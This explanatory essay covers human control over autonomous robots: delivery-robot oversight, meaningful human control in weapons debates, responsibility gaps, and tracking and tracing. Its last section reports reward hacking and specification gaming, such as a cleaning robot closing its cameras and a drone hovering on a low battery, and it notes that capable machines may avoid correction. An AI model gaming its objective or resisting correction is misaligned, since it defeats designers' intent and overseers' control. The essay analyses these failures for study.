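# Human control over autonomous robots: how it is lost, and who holds it

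## Autonomous robots and the people who can control them

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in the physical world without a human approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, pavement delivery robots, the machines that carry medicines around hospitals, and some weapons. Autonomy comes in degrees and varies with the task. A delivery robot may steer itself along a pavement for an hour and then need a person's help to cross a busy junction.

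Autonomous robots raise the questions of whether any human controls them and, if so, who. The second question matters because the company that built a robot, the customer using it and the people who share a street with it may want quite different things from it. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

### Sensing, deciding, acting

The small wheeled robots that deliver groceries and takeaway meals are fairly simple, and their makers explain them to the public at length. A robot from Starship, one of the larger makers, weighs about 80 pounds empty and travels at about 4 mph. It has twelve cameras, radar, and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light.

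Engineers describe the operation of an autonomous robot as a loop in which it senses, decides, acts, and then senses again. When a Starship robot reaches a kerb, its sensors register the road, the traffic and any people nearby. Its software checks its position against a map of permitted crossing points, which the company makes before it starts work in an area, and then estimates whether anything is coming. According to Starship's *What can we help you with?*, the robot does not cross if in doubt. If the way looks clear, it starts to cross, and the loop begins again with fresh readings. If a car then appears, the robot reverses to the kerb, which Starship tells drivers to regard as normal. No human need take part in any of this. People have already had most of their influence by then, through the map, the speed limit and the software that turns readings into a choice.

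That software can be of two kinds, and most robots use both. One kind is rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Starship describes a rule that makes its robot slow down if an object is beside it and stop if the object is in front. Anyone can read a rule like that, predict what it will do and change it. But nobody can write down what a bicycle looks like from every angle and in every light, so developers have the machine learn such things from examples. People label a large number of street images, and a training process adjusts the numerical weights inside a neural network until its answers match the labels. The resulting behaviour depends on the examples, sometimes in ways nobody chose. According to an article in Robotics & Automation News (2018), evenly sampled street pictures show plenty of pedestrians and cars, but too few bicycles and animals for a delivery robot's model to detect those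 reliably. Developers can compensate by building some knowledge into the network in advance, such as whether the robot is on a pavement or crossing a road, so that it has less to learn.

In a newer design, a neural network called a vision-language-action model handles more of the control loop. It takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. Developers typically start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with people steering them. Programmers don't write rules for specific objects such as cups. The user gains the ability to set a new task with a spoken sentence, but what the robot does in response still depends on training that the developer chose.

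The distinction between machines that follow fixed rules and machines that learn is older than any of these machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared game-playing programs that weigh each move by a fixed formula with programs that revise the formula after reviewing past games. He reported that the learning kind could beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control". The programmer had lost only the ability to predict how it would play, and could still switch it off or rewrite it.

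### Where the human stands

People commonly sort these arrangements by the human's position relative to the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes each act and a person must approve it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, a person sets the task and the machine carries it out on its own.

The scheme is coarse, and writers on weapons have split it more finely. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, set out five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

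- At level 1 a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- At level 2 a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
- At level 3 the program selects and a human must approve.
- At level 4 the program selects and attacks, but a supervisor can override it and abort.
- At level 5 the program works from goals that humans fixed beforehand, with no further human part.

The first three levels put a human in the loop, the fourth puts one on the loop, and the fifth puts one outside it. Civilian robots are rated on a different scale, so the same number can mean something different. When a delivery company advertises "Level 4" autonomy, it means the robot operates independently within defined conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which the builders designed the system.

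The human's role can also change during a single delivery. Starship's *7 million deliveries and counting* states that nobody controls its robots remotely. Yet according to Starship's *Robots rolling around the community* (2022), a robot in difficulty alerts a human assistant, who helps it out, and one person oversees tens of robots at a time, "confirming a robot's decisions". That person is in the loop while confirming a decision and back on the loop afterwards. Starship says its robots are over 99% autonomous, and an industry witness told a House of Commons committee that the figure was 98% of the time. These are the companies' own figures, and even if they are right, they show little about human control, because the remaining one or two per cent probably includes the awkward junctions where a human decision matters most.

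The remote human's role also matters. In remote assistance, the human advises and the robot keeps control of its own movement. For example, the human might confirm that the road is clear, after which the robot's software drives. In teleoperation, the human moves the robot directly. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that Coco Robotics, a competitor of Starship, relied on remote human drivers before it announced a model that runs without them. A company can therefore replace human drivers with software while keeping the same depots and similar-looking robots.

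Whether a remote operator steers a robot or approves its route affects who is responsible for an accident, but the difference can be unclear in practice. On 24 March 2026, a Coco robot collided with a bus shelter in Chicago. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a company vice president blamed dull light, which made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator's decision to go around a post by passing through the shelter. His account fits both an operator who steered the robot and one who approved its route. Either way, a human made the wrong choice, and Coco responded by retraining its operators.

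### An old worry about slow supervisors

A person on the loop is useful only if they notice trouble in time, and Wiener's essay remains the classic statement of why they may not. Wiener rejected the belief that people can interfere at any moment with a machine they have made. He granted that they might come to understand everything the machine does, but perhaps long after it has finished. By the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. He also saw that an off switch is not enough, because a supervisor without timely information doesn't know that the machine needs stopping. He compared this supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere once the machine is running, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the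 one they want.

Weapons turned human control over robots into a political dispute. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe its early history. In 2004 the roboticist Ronald Arkin presented a vision of robots that would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger. Sharkey replied that foreseeable technology did not support that hope, and that fast machines interacting with one another could speed up war beyond human control. He co-founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009. A coalition of non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, and states began discussing the subject at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014. The demand that gained the most support was for "meaningful human control", which is, roughly, enough control that the machine responds to human reasons and a person can fairly be held responsible for what it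 does. By 2020 writers were using the same phrase about autonomous cars and surgical robots.

### Who can hold control

At least five parties can have some control over a civilian robot, each of a different kind. One example is a pavement robot owned by Serve Robotics, an American company that had a fleet of over 2,000 at the end of 2025.

The developer designs the robot, trains its software and updates it. Serve's robots return each night to a depot for charging, maintenance and any upgrades, according to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors. A decision in the company's offices can therefore change how every machine behaves by the next morning, which no other party can do. But the developer can't foresee every situation a robot will meet. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares delivery robots with self-driving cars, which run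 into "edge cases", situations that nobody has yet modelled.

The operator puts the robot to work and supervises it. Serve is also the operator here, though a developer could sell its robots to another firm. Serve's remote supervisors watch video from the fleet and assist at crossings or wherever a robot cannot proceed, and its staff collect robots that break down or run low on charge. An operator can deal with one robot on one street, which a software update cannot do. But if the operator is a separate firm, it may be unable to change the software, in which case the robots will keep making the same mistake.

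Users have much less control. In Serve's description of a delivery, the restaurant's staff load the robot, and the customer meets it at the kerb and unlocks the cargo with an app. These users decide whether the robot makes a trip, but they can't control how fast it passes a pushchair on the way.

Bystanders have not agreed to anything, but they can probably make the robot stop by standing in front of it, since Serve fits it with collision avoidance. This control is real but crude and local, and it does not let them send the robot away. Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, told CBS News that he and his family instinctively got out of the way when one came towards them on the pavement. He then started a petition for the city to release its safety and disability-access findings, hold a public hearing and set clear rules. He could do little more, because the companies and the council made the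 decisions he objected to.

Public authorities can set rules that everyone else must follow. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) limited the robots to 5 mph on pavements and each operator to 75 devices in any one neighbourhood council area. It required a contact number on every machine, 24-hour data access, and the names, locations and training certificates of any remote operators. The city reserved the right to change the terms at any time, or to end a permit and give the operator ten business days to clear its fleet from the streets. Serve's latest robots can reach 11 mph, so a limit like this changes what they do, but only indirectly, because the developer has to put the city's limit into the software and officials cannot brake a particular robot themselves.

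### Two questions that come apart

In Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, a developer controlled delivery robots without the public having a say. Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*, a local newspaper report on a July 2026 council meeting, says Serve told the council that its robots had made 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025. The city had no rules for them. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that councillors said the robots had appeared without warning and that at first they did not know whose they were. In the same article, Ardy Kassakhian, now the mayor, complained that "no one asked us for permission". He had also watched a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person, and had seen broken-down robots blocking the way. Even if all 20,000 deliveries had gone exactly as Serve intended, showing that someone controlled the robots, his complaint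 would still apply, because it was about who held that control.

The council dealt with that complaint by voting, and better engineering could not have resolved it. In July it voted three to two to design a pilot scheme instead of suspending the robots. Butcher reported in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that the council later adopted a one-year version with 30 robots for each of two operators, under agreements that can end on 30 days' notice even if the company has done nothing wrong. Kassakhian had a public say in both decisions, but he voted against the pilot each time and was outvoted.

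Chicago is close to the opposite case. The council authorised the robots in advance, in 2022, under a permit scheme announced in the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. The scheme lapses after May 2027 unless the council acts. Residents have a dedicated category for robots on the city's complaints line, and Popular Science reported that one alderman temporarily barred both Serve and Coco from his ward. The public therefore has considerable power on paper, but on 22 March 2026, two days before the Coco collision, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter. GRASP Lab reported that Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors that normally cover for one another had failed at the same moment. He mentioned no human decision. If that account is right, neither the city nor the company was steering the robot when it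 crashed. Serve's remote supervisors could in principle have stepped in, so this is not a pure example. It would be one if the robot had no mobile connection, because Chicago could still revoke the permit but nobody could steer the robot.

Serve later used its control as the developer to change the robots' software so that they slow down near bus shelters. The change may well prevent another crash of this kind, but it gave the people of Chicago no more say over the robots.

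## What makes human control meaningful

If Serve's chief executive was right about the Chicago bus shelter crash, no human decision sent the robot through the glass. Someone can still pay for the shelter, but it is harder to say who, if anyone, did wrong. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody did wrong because no human could foresee or control what the machine did. Much of the writing on meaningful human control is about what kind of control would prevent such gaps.

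### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the gap its name in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the thought to autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person could have foreseen it and had some control over what caused it.
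2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on its training and on what it meets afterwards, so its makers cannot foresee or control each thing it does.
3. The people who use the machine usually know even less about how it reaches its choices, and cannot control them either.
4. The machine is not a fit object of blame, since it cannot understand an accusation or suffer a punishment.
5. So there will be some harms for which it is fair to blame nobody.

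Sparrow imagined a weapon that commits a war crime on its own initiative. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. Since he also believed that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

The second premise seems too strong. Wiener's checkers programmer could not predict the program's moves, but he could predict that it would play checkers. A company with 2,000 robots on the pavements can foresee that some of them will hit something, even if it can't foresee which one will hit which shelter. People ordinarily blame a builder who drops bricks from a roof without looking, even if he had no idea who was underneath. The gap therefore remains only where a developer took reasonable care and the harm was of a kind that nobody had thought of. Some would call that an accident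 and blame nobody, as they would with lightning, although a company chose to send the robot down the street.

The law can compensate an injured person by making a company pay whether or not it was at fault. That may be the right rule, but the person may also want someone to explain what happened or admit a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four gaps in responsibility, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes as interconnected. Suppose a robot that carries medicines around a public hospital knocks over a patient. There is a culpability gap if nobody did anything that deserves blame. There is a moral accountability gap if the nurse who sent the robot cannot explain to the patient why it turned when it did, and a public accountability gap if the hospital, as a public body, cannot explain it to an inquiry. There was an active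 responsibility gap before the accident if the engineers, managers and nurses did not see preventing it as their job, or had no means of doing so.

A good log of the robot's sensor readings would help the nurse and the hospital explain what happened, though it would not make anyone culpable. Giving named people clear duties before the robot enters the ward would help prevent harm. Insurance would compensate the patient but would not close any of the four gaps.

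### A phrase for weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from campaigners worried about weapons. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 coined it, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Article 36 had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in 2012. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British government policy, it made the ban part of a wider demand that international law should oblige states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

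The word "meaningful" rules out an arrangement in which a government promises that a human will always be involved, then has someone approve whatever appears on a screen. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) insisted that control had to amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco, a scholar of law and international relations, draws three elements of meaningful human control from the 2013 report. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the software made its suggestion, the objectives and the likely effects. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

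She finds fault with all three of Article 36's elements. She argues that the laws of war already require the information, and that requiring a positive action by a human removes the speed that makes an autonomous weapon worth having. She grants that accountability matters, but objects that it comes after the attack and has no effect on how the machine performs. This last objection is the least convincing, because a commander who expects to answer for a weapon has a reason to find out beforehand what it does. But accountability alone does not give anyone that knowledge, and none of the three elements specifies how a designer should provide it.

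### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to turn the phrase "meaningful human control" into design requirements. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of free will and moral responsibility.

Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person can be responsible for an action without having been able to do otherwise, an ability most people would consider necessary. For example, suppose a learner turns left in a car with dual controls. The instructor wanted a left turn and would have forced one, so the car would have gone left whatever the learner did. But the instructor never touched the controls. The learner turned because she saw the sign, so she is responsible for the turn. Fischer and Ravizza call this kind of control guidance control.

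*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises guidance control as having two conditions. The action must come from a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons for and against it, especially strong ones, and that mechanism must be the person's own. Someone acting under a compulsion fails the first condition because they don't respond to reasons. Someone under hypnosis may respond to reasons but fails the second, because the mechanism belongs to the hypnotist.

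This theory suits robots because it allows a person to be responsible for an action without operating the controls. When a robot acts, part of the mechanism that produces the action is outside the human mind, in software and sensors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore asked about the whole system what Fischer and Ravizza had asked about a mind, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

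Tracking requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Baum and colleagues explain the test as a counterfactual one, in the style of the philosopher Robert Nozick. For a reason R and a behaviour B, it comes to roughly this:

- if R held, the system would do B;
- if R did not hold, the system would not do B.

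Both lines of the test are needed. A robot that never crosses any road will always wait when a car is coming, but it will also wait when no car is coming, so it is not responding to the car. A Starship robot at a kerb waits for the car and crosses when the road is clear. If the company's engineers decided that it should leave more room for schoolchildren, they could change the software to make it do so. The Starship robot therefore passes the test, even though no human approves the crossing.

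When Serve's robot crashed into the bus shelter, it failed to respond to the reason not to drive through the glass, because its sensors did not detect the glass. One crash does not settle whether the robot tracks reasons, since Baum and colleagues define tracking as behaviour that varies systematically with reasons. Serve's later decision to slow its robots near shelters is some evidence of tracking over a longer period. A landmine does not track reasons at all, because it explodes under a soldier or a farmer regardless of what the person who laid it would have wanted.

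Tracing requires a system to be designed so that people can trace any outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or operating it. Baum and colleagues add that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a proper position to bear moral responsibility for it. The landmine may well meet this condition, since the officer who laid it knew exactly how it worked.

Tracing requires more than identifying the operator, as two imagined versions of the Coco crash show. In the first, the remote operator knows that the sensors can miss glass in dull light, has time to look at the picture, and sends the robot through the shelter anyway. The broken glass traces to the operator. In the second, nobody has told the operator about glass, and the engineers who know about it don't know that operators approve such routes. Several people each have part of the necessary knowledge, but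 nobody understands enough to answer for the result. Tracing therefore fails, even though the company could still find the operator's name on a rota.

A robot can meet both conditions without a human in the loop, provided its behaviour responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. If a person approves every action without understanding any of them, the robot may still meet neither condition. Article 36, by contrast, asked for a positive human act at the start of each attack.

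### Braking now and getting home

A driver has many reasons at once, and a car may respond to some but not others. As Baum and colleagues describe, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort these reasons by how close they are to the action. Proximal reasons are narrow and close in time, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and more remote, such as plans, values, the commitments that go with a job, or the aim of getting home safely.

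A self-driving car can respond to every proximal reason, slowing for pedestrians and yielding at junctions, and still miss a distal one. If its passenger wanted to get home safely rather than quickly, the car fails them by taking an icy short cut instead of the gritted main road. A car can also follow the distal reason but miss a proximal one, since a car that holds firmly to the safest line may resist a driver who has just seen a cyclist.

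Failures to track distal reasons are hard to notice because they can result from a series of acts that are each acceptable. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a software agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a full slot. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, whose requests tend to come at short notice, although the leader cares a great deal about supervising them. A fleet of delivery robots could fail similarly if every robot chose the least crowded pavement and they all ended up on the same quiet street.

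A human who approves one action at a time will have trouble catching this. Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to set down the task's purposes, limits and values before the agent starts, along with the conditions under which it must call for a human. That person then reviews what the agent did and revises the instructions. They accept that the first instructions will miss things, because nobody can write everything down in advance. Such gaps are tolerable for an agent that sorts email, but a robot acting on incomplete instructions may injure a pedestrian.

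### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues brought tracking and tracing closer to an engineering specification. They derived four properties from the two conditions, which George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, restate:

- The builders define a moral operational design domain clearly, and mechanisms keep the system within it.
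- The humans and the system have compatible representations of each other, of their surroundings and of that domain.
- Humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- Each action links explicitly to at least one human who is aware of being responsible.

An ordinary operational design domain covers only the conditions a machine can handle, while a moral one also covers where it ought to act. For example, a delivery robot's builders might decide to keep it off the pavement outside a school when pupils are going home, even if it could manage the route.

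The third property requires a person to have both the authority and the ability to control the robot. People often have only one of these. A remote supervisor may be allowed to stop a robot but be unable to because the mobile connection has been lost, while a passer-by could pick the robot up and turn it round but has no authority to do so.

Properties like these can easily become a box-ticking exercise. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms for disaster response, describes how organisations turn a principle such as meaningful human control into audit trails, checklists and formal authorisations. They can then demonstrate control on paper without supporting anyone's judgment. The fourth property is the easiest to meet only on paper, because a company can readily attach a name to each of a robot's actions, while making sure that the named person understands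 the robot takes much more work.

### A drone that did not wait

Trabucco's essay opens with an invented case that tests the account well. A Reaper drone with AI software detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It alerts its operators and asks for permission to strike. With three seconds of good conditions left, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor refused. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die.

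The drone fails the tracking condition when judged against the operator's reasons. It would have fired at the same moment even if the operator had been about to refuse, so its behaviour did not depend on what the operator concluded. The operator was still deliberating and had not yet found sufficient reason to kill, so a system that tracked the operator's reasons would not have fired.

Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to look only at the operator. She also asks about the developers and the campaign planner who brought the weapon into the area and authorised strikes in remote places. In her view, humans can exercise control at the design stage, in operational planning and during the engagement itself, though she does not claim that the three add up to meaningful control. Designers also influence the final seconds through the wording the operator sees. An operator who reads that there is a 95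 per cent chance that the target is an enemy may respond differently from one who reads that there is a 5 per cent chance that it is not.

Who controlled the strike depends on why the drone fired without an answer, which she does not specify. If somebody built it to treat silence as consent when time was running out, the operator had a short opportunity to object but never a veto. Control lay with whoever chose that default and whoever deployed the drone knowing about it. Those people are responsible for the deaths, so there is no responsibility gap, although an inquiry might easily blame the operator instead.

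Or perhaps nobody chose this behavior. The drone might have learned in training that striking within the time window scores well and waiting does not, and the testers might never have tried it with a slow operator. Then there may be a real gap in responsibility, unless the testers should have foreseen the problem. They probably should have, because people often hesitate before killing someone.

On either reading, control was lost before the drone took off, and the planner contributed to the loss. The distal reason for allowing strikes only in remote places was presumably to spare civilians. Once that reason had become a rule about location, the approaching boundary was a reason for the drone to hurry, whereas the people behind the rule would probably have wanted it to take more care near houses.

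### What drivers feel and what they control

Real drivers face a milder version of the operator's position. Most automated driving systems on sale today steer and control speed while the driver supervises and stays legally responsible. George and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, tested whether such drivers feel in control and whether their behaviour at the wheel reflects that feeling.

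Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 used a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. They drove about 1.4 kilometres of rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, without using the pedals, and had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. In every automated run, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, and it gave no warning. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that the system might make dangerous mistakes and that they would need to step in.

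Each driver did one manual run and then four runs in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, driver and software turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the software's steering as a force. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver pushes the wheel with more than 0.2 newton metres, the software loses authority, and it begins to regain it once the driver has relaxed for more than a second. After every run, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, such as that they had sufficient control or that the car had understood their intentions.

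Drivers behaved better under shared control. They reacted sooner to the failure, intervened more often, needed less peak force and kept more time between themselves and a collision. They also tended to rate their control higher in this mode, though that comparison was exploratory.

The researchers predicted fifteen links between measurements of behaviour and drivers' ratings of how they felt, and the data confirmed only one. The more the driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood. Fifteen tests at the usual one-in-twenty threshold would produce nearly one false positive on average by chance, but this result (p = 0.001) is probably too strong for that. Drivers who took longer to react to the failure reported more control, a statistically significant link (p = 0.014) but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

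That result is uncomfortable because a slow reaction to a motorcyclist is a poor sign of control. Shared control had both the quicker reactions and the higher ratings, which does not fit the explanation that confident drivers grow complacent and respond late. Drivers may instead feel more in charge when they react late because they have to make a larger correction. The experiment had 24 drivers from one university's student and research community, so neither explanation is secure, and George and colleagues present it as a trial of their method.

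George and colleagues also acknowledge that the car did not understand its drivers. Its software followed a prerecorded path and did not adjust to the person at the wheel, so the feeling of being understood must have come from how the steering behaved. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel it, even where the system's limits might have left them unable to do what was expected. A manufacturer could therefore probably improve scores like these by making the steering smoother and telling drivers firmly that they are responsible, without changing how the car responds to human reasons.

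Interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driving features, published in 2025, come closer to ordinary driving. George and colleagues accept that one can infer partial alignment with the principles of meaningful human control from earlier evaluations based on user interviews, but object that the interviewers had not designed their questions to measure it. Better questions would help only partly. Drivers can report whether the car did what they wanted and whether they felt responsible for what it did. But they usually can't know what the car would have done if the reasons had been different, which is what tracking concerns, or how well an engineer understood the software, which tracing may depend on.

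### Control over what, and for what

Some critics complain that "meaningful human control" can mean almost anything. Robbins, whose analysis Liu and Xu mention, examines the phrase word by word. "Meaningful" may describe the control, which must then be more than a button press, or the human, who must then be competent to exercise it. The human may be a designer, an operator, a passer-by or a government. The object of control may be the training data, the machine's actions, or the decision to allow the machine at all.

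UNIDIR noticed the same problem in 2014. Article 36 had asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, but others were already using the phrase without mentioning individual attacks, so it could refer to control over whole weapon systems or over critical functions such as selecting a target. A state that designed a reliable weapon could then claim to control it even if no human made a decision about a particular attack.

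UNIDIR answered that a norm may not need a precise definition, since the laws of war forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. That is reasonable for diplomats, who can agree on a phrase first and argue about its application later, but it gives engineers little help. Tracking and tracing do help engineers, because they define what control consists of. But they define it in only one sense, which won't satisfy anyone who wanted a soldier to decide on each attack.

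A related complaint is that people demand human control without saying what it is for, even though the purpose determines where the human should be. If the purpose is safety, a person should be involved only where evidence shows that this reduces accidents. If the purpose is responsibility, somebody must have clear duties and the knowledge to carry them out, but need not be present when the robot acts. People who think it degrading for a machine to decide that a human should die will want a human to make the final decision, even one who makes more mistakes than the machine. Where the complaint is about permission, as in Glendale, the council should decide.

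The purpose of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is responsibility, but not everyone who uses the account shares that purpose. Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of a control gap, and describe the task as building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable rather than finding someone to blame. The two aims can conflict. An emergency brake that the driver cannot override might save lives but leave the driver less answerable for what the car does. If a regulator requires meaningful human control without choosing between these aims, it leaves the choice to the developer who designs the brake.

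### Whose reasons

Tracking has a more serious gap. It requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans, but the account leaves open which reasons and which humans are relevant.

Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues report, distinguishes considerations that happen to move a person from reasons that really count for or against an action. He thinks tracking must concern reasons that really count, since a robot that faithfully serves a reckless owner is not under meaningful control. But such reasons may count for everybody. If the danger to a child is a reason for anyone to stop a robot, then a robot that stops for the child is not tracking the reasons of its owner or developer in particular. Its good behaviour therefore doesn't show who controls it, or who should answer for it when it behaves badly.

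Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people through their roles. The research leader has reasons to protect her students' time because she supervises them, and to keep manuscripts confidential because her institution has rules about them. An agent that tracks those reasons is tracking hers, so the responsibility is also hers. They accept that this restricts the theory to cases where the reasons the agent tracks belong to someone in this way.

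The restriction matters a great deal for robots on pavements. The reply works for a research leader and her own assistant, but the developer, users, bystanders and council around a delivery robot in Glendale all have roles that give them conflicting reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the humans who design and deploy the system, so a bystander's wishes seem to count only as far as those humans treat them as moral reasons. On that reading, a robot could meet both conditions through Serve's engineers alone, and Kassakhian's complaint would stand. Neither condition contains a rule for deciding between Serve and the city.

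## Why a robot's behaviour can depart from what its designers intended

Even if Serve and the city of Glendale agreed in writing on what a delivery robot should do, the robot might do something else. There are four main arguments for expecting this, and people often blur them together when they talk about machines "getting out of control". The first is that the designers' stated objective omits something they wanted. The second is that behaviour learned from examples breaks down in conditions unlike those examples. The third concerns robots that interact with other robots or with markets, and the fourth is that a capable machine pursuing a goal has some reason to avoid correction. The evidence for these arguments is very uneven, and it is strongest for the breakdown of learned behaviour.

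### An objective with something missing

The argument about omissions runs as follows:

1. Designers have to state what they want in a form that a machine can measure, such as a score or a condition to check.
2. Any such statement leaves out part of what they want, because between people much of it goes without saying.
3. A machine that gets better at satisfying the statement will sometimes do so at the expense of the missing part.
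4. So a robot can do exactly what its designers wrote and still not do what they wanted.

BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household activities for testing robots, includes cooking bacon. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study of how OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controls robots, examines how that activity defines success. Bacon counts as cooked if its temperature has ever passed a threshold, so burned bacon also counts. The robot succeeds as soon as every condition holds at once, and no condition requires it to turn off the stove. It could therefore get full marks even if it burned the bacon and left the stove on.

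The study then drafts a specification for judging how well a robot fulfils the request "make breakfast". Toast alone earns half marks, toast with an egg earns 0.8, and adding coffee earns full marks. The resident has to leave 15 minutes after the request, so the marks shrink if breakfast comes later than that and reach zero at 30 minutes. The robot must never start a fire or touch anyone. It must close the refrigerator within a minute of opening it and turn off an empty burner within two minutes. This specification is much better, but it doesn't mention leaving some milk for the next person.

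Pan and colleagues sorted such mistakes into three types in 2022, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). In a misweighting error, the objective contains the right things in the wrong proportions, as when a delivery robot earns more reward for saving a minute than it loses for forcing a pedestrian off the pavement. In an ontological error, the designers choose the wrong measure for the idea they had in mind. In an example from 2016, an imaginary cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras. In a scope error, the designers measure the right thing over too small a range. The bacon goal is a scope error because it ignores everything after the first moment of success.

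Reward hacking occurs when a machine raises its score in a way that its designers would reject. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to training machines by reward, describes a drone that collects reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. It also summarises a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if a machine can increase it while decreasing what the designers actually value. By that definition, most rewards in practical use are hackable to some degree.

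Designers can often repair a gap once they know about it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), the researchers deliberately built a gap between a simulated cleaner's score and its true purpose, so that they could measure exactly what a constraint did to it. The same paper recalls a proof from 1999 that removes one common loophole. Suppose a delivery robot earns a bonus for every metre it moves towards the customer and loses nothing for moving away. It can collect bonuses all day by rolling back and forth. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it has the form

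F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ measures how promising a situation is, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The robot loses on the return journey whatever it gained on the way out, so the trick no longer earns it extra reward.

Repairs like these depend on somebody having noticed the loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the fault may lie in the training environment, as a bug or a missing rule, rather than in the reward, and that the boundary between the two kinds of fault is fuzzy. A developer who corrects the reward may therefore leave the real problem in the environment.

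A more serious objection is that the argument assumes a machine that optimises hard for a score. Developers instead train many newer robots to copy recordings of people doing the task. A network that copies a cook who turns off the stove will probably turn it off too, without anyone having to write that rule down. Recordings can still stop too early or leave out accidents such as a pan catching fire, so copying does not prevent omissions, but it does remove most of the pressure to find loopholes.

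A robot can also neglect a duty when its objective is not at fault. The study of GPT-6 Astra also put the model in charge of a robot in a simulated flat and gave it ordinary requests. While putting away groceries, it opened the refrigerator for the milk, turned to carrying fruit, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. While moving a book to tidy a desk, it knocked other things onto the floor. Nobody had told it to close the door, but the researchers attribute these lapses to the model attending to the object in hand and losing track of the rest of the home. If so, a fuller list of duties might help the people judging the robot more than the robot itself. There were few runs, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

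### Conditions unlike the training

A robot can also go wrong when its objective is good. Developers train it on examples and then test it in similar situations. Success in those tests gives only indirect evidence of what the robot will do elsewhere, and a robot working in streets or kitchens will keep encountering situations that the examples did not include. It can therefore pass all its tests and still fail at work in ways its developers did not expect.

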